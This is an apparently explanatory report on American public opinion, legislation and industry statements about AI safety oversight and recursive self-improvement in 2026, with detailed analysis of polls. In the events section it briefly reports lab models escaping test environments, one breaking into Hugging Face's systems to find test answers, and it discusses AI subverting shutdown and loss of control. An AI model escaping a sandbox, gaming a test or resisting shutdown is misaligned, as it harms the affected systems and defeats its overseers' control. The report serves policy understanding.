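# Public and Lawmaker Attitudes to AI Safety Oversight and the Policy Debate on Self-Improving AI

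## Self-improving AI and how it became a political question

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human work. The part that can be measured is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. For decades, recursive self-improvement interested mathematicians, philosophers and a small group of AI safety researchers. In 2026 it became a subject of opinion polls, congressional hearings, bills and diplomacy. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) had begun to publish figures on how much of their own work they hand to AI, and some of their employees and chief executives asked governments for the means to slow down. The resulting debate is about oversight, meaning outside checks on AI developers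 such as testing, reporting, audits, licences or the power to stop a model.

### From automated research to self-improvement

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running computing clusters, supervising the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how much of both kinds of work AI now does.

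One example shows what it means for an AI to do a step of AI research. With each release, Anthropic staff give the new model a program that trains a small AI system and tell it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't show how much a real training run would speed up, but they do allow a fair comparison between models, and between models and people.

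Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how much AI took part in each category, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. No category had reached full autonomy. Anthropic's own models did both the investigating and the grading, which makes the figures weaker evidence for outsiders.

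Recursive self-improvement does not follow automatically from figures like these. People set the goal and the measure of success in the speedup test, and they also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules in a more ambitious experiment that Favaro and Clark report. In that experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

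A model's ability to choose what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The second result is more sobering because the first set contains only human mistakes.

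Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 90% and *s* at 50, the total gain is about 8.5-fold. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push it past tenfold while people do the remaining tenth at the old pace. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. A runaway process also requires each generation of AI to find further improvements about as easily as the previous one did. If every generation added only half the gain of the one before, progress would level off even without people involved.

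AI companies disagree about what counts as self-improvement. Associated Press reporters found that some include any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others include only fully autonomous work (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that self-improvement in the looser sense has gone on for years, with engineers using one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

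The end point that worries people most is superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bills and polls define it differently. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders applied the word to systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments. The legislation would also ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, which a system might be able to do without being better than people at much else. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, is a separate idea and could happen without superintelligence. Favaro and Clark explain why self-improvement would make it more likely. Today's models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and if models build their successors, those rare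 faults could compound with each generation while people understand them less and less.

### Why governments took an interest

Developers use their strongest models in-house before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. A rule that takes effect at a model's public release therefore misses the period in which the model may be doing AI research. In August 2026, the office of Rep. George Whitesides said in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the public does not always see the most advanced systems, and that the federal government cannot reliably track how fast these systems are improving at AI research or notice a sudden leap. In September, Common Dreams reported a related complaint from JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen that the country had no comprehensive federal AI regulation and no agency able to investigate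 a serious AI incident.

Voluntary disclosure fills some of the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is serious, because a public account of what makes AI research faster also shows other developers how to do it. But the redactions leave outside readers to take the conclusions largely on trust, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

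The pace of AI progress makes the problem worse. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. According to Anthropic, that length used to double about every seven months and more recently doubled about every four. At the recent rate, it grows eightfold in a year, and many bills spend longer than that in committee. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

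Sceptics doubt that the loop will close on anything like that schedule. Thickstun told the Associated Press that prominent researchers have tried for years to get AI models to train better ones, with only minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Limits on chips and electricity could slow progress before any limit on intelligence does. The companies' own productivity figures also tend to be too high. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company itself says that almost certainly overstates the real gain. There have also been false alarms. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

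Favaro and Clark take the bottleneck argument seriously and make a stall one of their three scenarios. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability that Anthropic measures has so far kept rising along the same curve, and because most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which models now do well, while breakthroughs are years apart. The two sides disagree mainly about whether models will learn to judge what to research, as they have learned other skills. The failed forecast of 2023 is only weak evidence on this question. It shows that an insider can be badly wrong about timing, but it was made before models could do most of the work that Anthropic now measures.

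### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to the letters of 2023

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it stayed docile enough to explain how to control it. The argument remained mostly academic until chatbots made AI a household subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the deep learning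 pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading lab paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that one. Neither text focused on automated AI R&D, which drew attention later. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely on social media only after Anthropic's essay of June 2026.

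### The events of 2026

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology firms and other organisations, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. Although the episode concerned cybersecurity rather than self-improvement, it gave officials a concrete case of a company holding a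 model much stronger than anything on sale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

Anthropic's essay on self-improvement followed on June 4. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to pause, though they did not ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

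On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. One of them was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left its usual safeguards off. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how products on sale behave, but stronger evidence about the risks of work inside a lab, where automated AI R&D takes place. About a week later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got out of a test environment and into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations, as PBS reported.

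On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". This request is narrower than that of the 2023 pause letter because it seeks the means to slow down without setting a date for using them. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The count doesn't measure opinion across the companies, because nobody recorded how many employees saw the letter and declined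 to sign.

Public attention jumped on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to Huamani (2026), and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any company equity would have vested, which countered the suspicion of a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been saying similar things for years. Within days, several members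 of Congress called for hearings or new laws.

Four days after the resignation, the heads of the largest labs called for a slowdown. On the morning of September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis said the details needed working through. Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown, arguing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that he ranked an international "speed limit"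 on recursive self-improvement among the hardest agreements to reach.

Opposition came the same day. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was an election-season manoeuvre or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On November 30 Amodei published principles for legislation and announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

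### Attitudes, statements and acts

Evidence of how the public and lawmakers responded to these events covers attitudes, statements and acts. Polls, survey experiments and questionnaires to officials measure attitudes. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers can shift with the wording of the question and may reveal little about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Letters, speeches and questions at hearings are statements. They publicly tie a named person or group to a position, but the speaker chooses the audience and may want something from it. Acts, such as votes, enacted laws, campaign donations and resignations that forfeit equity, involve a sacrifice or change something. Sacks was in effect asking the labs to act on a statement, and Anthropic's six-week delay was a modest act. Sanders's office made the same point from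 the other side of the debate, contrasting the labs' earlier written promises to halt development if safety fell behind with their continued race to build stronger models. A newly introduced bill is closer to a statement than its legal language suggests, because a sponsor can file it alone and most bills never reach a vote.

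## National polls on AI risk, pace and government control

In national polls in 2026, between 60% and 70% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, and larger majorities wanted safety rules for the companies that build it. Polls already showed this concern about speed in February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and long before the heads of the labs called for a slowdown. The polls are therefore good evidence of what Americans think about AI, but weaker evidence that the year's warnings changed their views.

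### The polls of September 2026

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, about two weeks after the lab leaders' call. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

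AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. People who rate goals one at a time can call all of them important, so the order is more informative than the percentages. Competing with China ranked last of the six goals, although President Trump's case against slowing down rests on it.

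The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, dealt more directly with the dangers that the labs had described. It found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Concern about survival is broader than concern about loss of control, since someone who fears that terrorists will design a virus with AI could answer "very concerned" to the first question and still choose human misuse in the second.

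In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% against. The second result is stronger evidence of support because the question mentioned a drawback, though it left out other possible ones, such as losing ground to China.

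Quinnipiac then offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% said companies should stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, which is milder than a ban, and 47% said they should slow down. Less than a quarter chose the other two statements or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though the poll also found optimism about scientific advances. The same week, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

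These questions measure a general wariness of powerful AI, and none of them mentions AI that builds its own successors. The surveys in which people choose between policies on superintelligence come closer to automated AI R&D.

### Samples and sampling error

Sampling error is the chance difference between the people a pollster reaches and the whole population. In a simple random sample of *n* people, where everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. For 2,140 people, that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or about ±2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports ±2.9.

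The poll's margin of error is 2.9 points, rather than the 2.1 expected from a simple random sample of 2,140 people, mostly because of weighting. AP-NORC uses a probability panel, whose members NORC recruited by random selection from the population. Some kinds of people join or answer less often than others, so the pollster gives each of their answers more weight, which makes the estimate vary more by chance. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, is (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 people (2,140 divided by 1.9). The true share of adults who think AI is developing too fast is probably between 61% and 67%, a clear majority.

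The margin of error covers only chance, and the pollsters' methods can introduce other errors. Quinnipiac dials phone numbers at random and uses live interviewers. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) surveyed 1,316 adults this way in May, with a margin of ±3.4 points. CBS News uses YouGov's panel of volunteers, so its results depend on weighting to resemble the population. CBS News/YouGov (2026) interviewed 2,064 adults in May and reported a margin of ±2.7 points. The results were weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote (CBS News, 2026). Weighting works if volunteers think like other people with the same characteristics. On AI they may not, because people who choose to answer online surveys could well use AI more than others do. Fox News and NBC News interview registered voters, which leaves out non-citizens and many young adults.

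Question wording also affects the results. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a February survey said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while 19% thought the pace was right and 2% too slow. Hardly anyone was unsure in AP-NORC's results, where 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow. The share saying "too fast" is apparently less sensitive to wording than the shares giving other answers. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a February poll that asked about the use of AI instead of its development, and 6 in 10 voters said it was moving too quickly. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* covered an Economist/YouGov poll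 in which the share was 71%.

Questions about AI's overall value produce less stable answers. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 57% said the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% said the opposite, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about AI in science and technology and found more favorable views, with 45% agreeing that it would make life better for the average person and 35% that it would make life worse. About 70% of its respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both.

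### Changes over time

To find out whether warnings moved opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after them. Both polls have sampling error, and the margin on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. If each poll has a margin of ±3.4 points, a change has to exceed about 4.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (The threshold is somewhat lower for shares far from 50%.)

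*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 30, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53%, a change well within sampling error. Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation all came between the two polls. This is good evidence against a large shift in how people see AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, since a person can find AI useful at work and still become more afraid of what it might do in ten years.

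*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of adults from a probability panel. The center surveyed 1,330 people between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 answering both times. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%, with a 95% confidence interval on the change from −2.1 to +7.2 points. Comparing each person's two answers removes some of the noise and gives a rise of 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. A small increase is plausible, but the data do not establish one because both intervals include zero.

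Among Republicans, whose party controls the White House, the same share rose from 53% to 58%, but that change is within the margin of error. Each wave had only about 510 Republicans, and applying Annenberg's design effect of 1.67 gives a margin on the change of roughly ±8 points. Both waves were also too early to capture reactions to the events that drew the most attention, because interviewing ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

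The one answer that did change was opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% (the interval for the increase is 6.9 to 16.6 points). It rose among both Republicans (39% to 54%) and Democrats (57% to 69%). Annenberg's survey could evidently detect a large shift over four months, which makes it more believable that views on regulation barely changed.

Other pollsters have followed opinion for longer. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) runs a series with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares feelings about AI in August 2026 with those in late 2024. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated several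 questions it had asked in April 2025.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | No |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | Narrowly, if both margins were about ±3.4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, Feb.–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | No |
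| The same, Republicans only (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 53% | 58% | No |
| Oppose new local data centers (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% | 61% | Yes |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, summer 2023 | Yes |
| The same (Pew Research Center) | 52%, summer 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | No |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | Yes, if both margins were below ±5.6 |
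| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | Yes, if both margins were below ±7.7 |

The biggest jump in concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when Pew's figure rose 14 points. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup's figure has also changed little overall since 2023, when it was 40%. It fell over the next two years, then rose eight points in the last year. Rutgers found a rise in anger, which a question about concern could miss. Fox News found a slower increase in the intensity of worry. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

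Annenberg's repeat interviews also show how firmly people hold these views. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on data centers, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers. So a fair number of people changed their answers within four months, even where the national total stayed the same. Some of that change is real reconsideration, and some is noise from offhand answers to questions people have not thought much about.

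### Party, age and use of AI

Majorities of both parties say that AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but Democrats are more likely to say so than Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to Labow. That 22-point gap is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which would be about seven points even if each party made up only a third of the sample. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 9% of Republicans said it had done too much.

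The parties differ more over the goals of regulation. Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats rated human control, workers' protection and innovation as high priorities, but Republicans put more weight on growth and competing with China, and Democrats on the environment. The parties also split over diplomacy in a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026). About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Overall, 51% favored coordination and 49% favored acting independently. This split matters for any slowdown that depends on China's cooperation.

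The partisan gap may be fairly new. In late 2024, Rutgers found that more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (45%) had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Control of the White House has changed since then, which probably affects how people answer. In Fox's February poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority (57%) trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly.

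Young adults are more pessimistic than older people about what AI will do. Annenberg found in the summer that 47% of people under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. That 17-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 11 points, based on 213 younger and 289 older respondents. Voters aged 18 to 34 were also among the most negative groups in NBC's poll, and Gallup found that young respondents' views of AI worsened more than other people's.

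Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about the pace of AI. Ortutay and Sanders write that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Fox found the reverse in February, when voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. The Economist/YouGov poll also found the reverse, with 79% of the oldest group saying so. Fox surveyed only voters and YouGov's panel is opt-in, either of which could skew the results for young people. Young people may also have grown more worried about speed between spring and autumn. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

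People who use AI often view it more favorably than non-users do, but most still want more regulation. Annenberg grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one, while among non-users 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Yet 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Similarly, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about the technology, compared with half of all Americans. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so these differences don't show that using it improves people's opinions. The groups' membership also changes between waves, with Annenberg counting 546 heavy users in the first and 483 in the second.

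### Trust in companies, parties and government

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the May CBS News/YouGov poll, 78% thought AI companies were seeking more power for themselves. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27% over a year, a change so small that only large samples in both years could confirm it.

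David Sacks replied to the lab leaders' call for a slowdown by saying it might be a bid for regulatory capture, and the public evidently shares some of his suspicion. Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted the executives who had just asked for a slower pace, but they still supported slower development and independent standards by wide margins. Their support therefore can't rest mainly on trust in those executives. It may even come from distrust, since people who distrust a company have a reason to want someone else to check its work.

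Polls also show little public confidence in the government's oversight of AI. In the CBS poll, 67% doubted that the government would ensure the proper use of AI. In Fox's February poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. The two-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party.

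In Annenberg's first wave, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments, and 33% were not sure. The 52% figure gives only limited support to pre-emption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same matter, because Annenberg did not ask whether states should lose their own rules if Congress passes weak ones or none.

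### How much AI matters to people

Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problems without suggesting any. In the questions above, the interviewer raises AI first, so the answers don't show how people rank it against prices, health care or immigration. A person who says "very concerned" when asked about human survival might not think about AI in an ordinary week.

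Annenberg asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, and the share answering "a great deal" or "a lot" was 45% in late winter and 43% in early summer. Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's essay on self-improvement came out between the two polls, with no visible effect on how much people reported hearing about AI. About a quarter of adults had heard little or nothing.

Most voters also did not yet favor either party on AI. In the NBC poll, 20% thought Republicans were better at handling the issue and 19% thought Democrats were (The Greek Courier, 2026). Both shares were lower than either party's share on any other issue in the survey. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff, whose firm helped to run the poll, called AI "up for grabs".

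People think of everyday harms from AI more readily than of rogue machines. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported an April Fox poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped, while 56% said it hurt job creation and 21% said it helped. Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and employment, though 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer people feel personally threatened. In Annenberg's first wave, 29% were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, rising to 44% among people aged 30 to 49. Voters are therefore ready for political arguments about work and children, but politicians would have to do more explaining to interest them in how AI companies automate their research.

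Opposition to data centers is the clearest sign that public feeling is intensifying. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who *strongly* opposed a new data center in their area rose from 31% to 44% in four months. By October, Ortutay and Sanders reported, data centers had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

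## Polls that make people choose between policies

Majorities of Americans support a pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and mandatory safety standards when pollsters ask about each proposal separately. When people have to choose, most prefer standards to a ban, but they also prefer a ban to no regulation.

Support for a single proposal is hard to interpret because people compare it with whatever they imagine would happen otherwise. One person may support a pause because they want AI research to stop, and another because they think the only alternative is to let companies do as they like. People can also support several policies that a government could not carry out together. Forced-choice questions ask respondents to pick between stated alternatives, so everyone makes the same comparison, but they cover only the options that the pollster lists.

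### A ban, safety standards or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the alternative matters. The institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 through opt-in panels, with a reported margin of error of ±4.2 points. It paired three policies with one another:

- **No regulation:** users of AI bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models face no additional rules.
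- **A ban:** building AI more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research proves it safe.
- **Mandatory standards:** companies must put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models, including guardrails that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.

The survey also included three similar choices about local data centers. The party figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of each question. Each cell shows the share choosing the first option, followed by the share choosing the second. The rest were not sure.

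| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Ban or standards | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |
| No new local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| No new local data centers, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38–47 | 44–44 | 29–54 | 41–42 |
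| Data centers with AI guardrails, or data centers without AI rules | 73–6 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. The description of the ban also changed slightly, from requiring research to "prove that these systems would be safe" to requiring it to "prove that these more powerful models would be safe". This small difference in wording is very unlikely to explain the 42-point drop.

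The institute doesn't report a smaller sample for either question, so presumably everyone answered both. If so, at least 29% of voters (63 + 66 − 100) chose both the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban. These choices fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

Of the same voters, 82% agreed with a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Only 21% preferred a similar ban when the alternative was standards. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since the ban covered AI more powerful than today's, which may not be smarter than humans. Voters responding to the statement also had no other policy to choose.

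The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. The poll results fit this interpretation, but a majority of Republicans still preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. If Congress fails to agree on standards, the public would evidently prefer something closer to a ban than to the status quo.

The way the institute described the options probably helped the standards option win. The no-regulation option let developers off entirely, which few opponents of new AI rules would recognise as their position. The standards option listed the disasters the rules would prevent, as if the rules were sure to work. The institute writes that it presented regulation with the counterargument, but its descriptions of these three policies include none. People also tend to prefer a middle option to the extremes on either side,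 so the choice of extremes partly determines the result.

In the institute's toplines, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation, and 14 points more likely to refuse data centers that came without AI rules. Both gaps are larger than the 11-point gap on export controls that the institute calls the widest in the survey, and they contradict its claim that partisan differences are negligible. The margin of error on a gap between the parties is about ten points. The parties agree closely on standards.

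### Data centers and state laws

The data-center questions allow a cleaner comparison because both used identical wording for the ban. Support for barring new data centers from the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Opposition to data centers in other polls may also depend on the alternative. However, the guardrails had little to do with how data centers affect nearby residents. They covered the safety, security and transparency of AI systems, along with job protections such as retraining, but not electricity, water or noise. The list was also long enough to offer something to almost everyone.

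The AI Policy Institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was a data center without guardrails. When voters could also refuse the data center, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted it.

In other forced choices, voters preferred required government review of AI models before release over voluntary review, 65% to 22%, and standards set by the government over standards set by companies, 62% to 24%. Only 50% of voters under 35 chose required review.

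Of those polled, 20% would let states set their own AI rules, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes federal legislation, and 16% would not let them regulate AI. The institute adds the first two figures and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the last two would be just as fair, and would show that 66% accept states having no say once Congress has acted. The 50% in the middle oppose pre-emption without a federal law to replace the state rules, but may well accept it with one.

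### Polls on superintelligence

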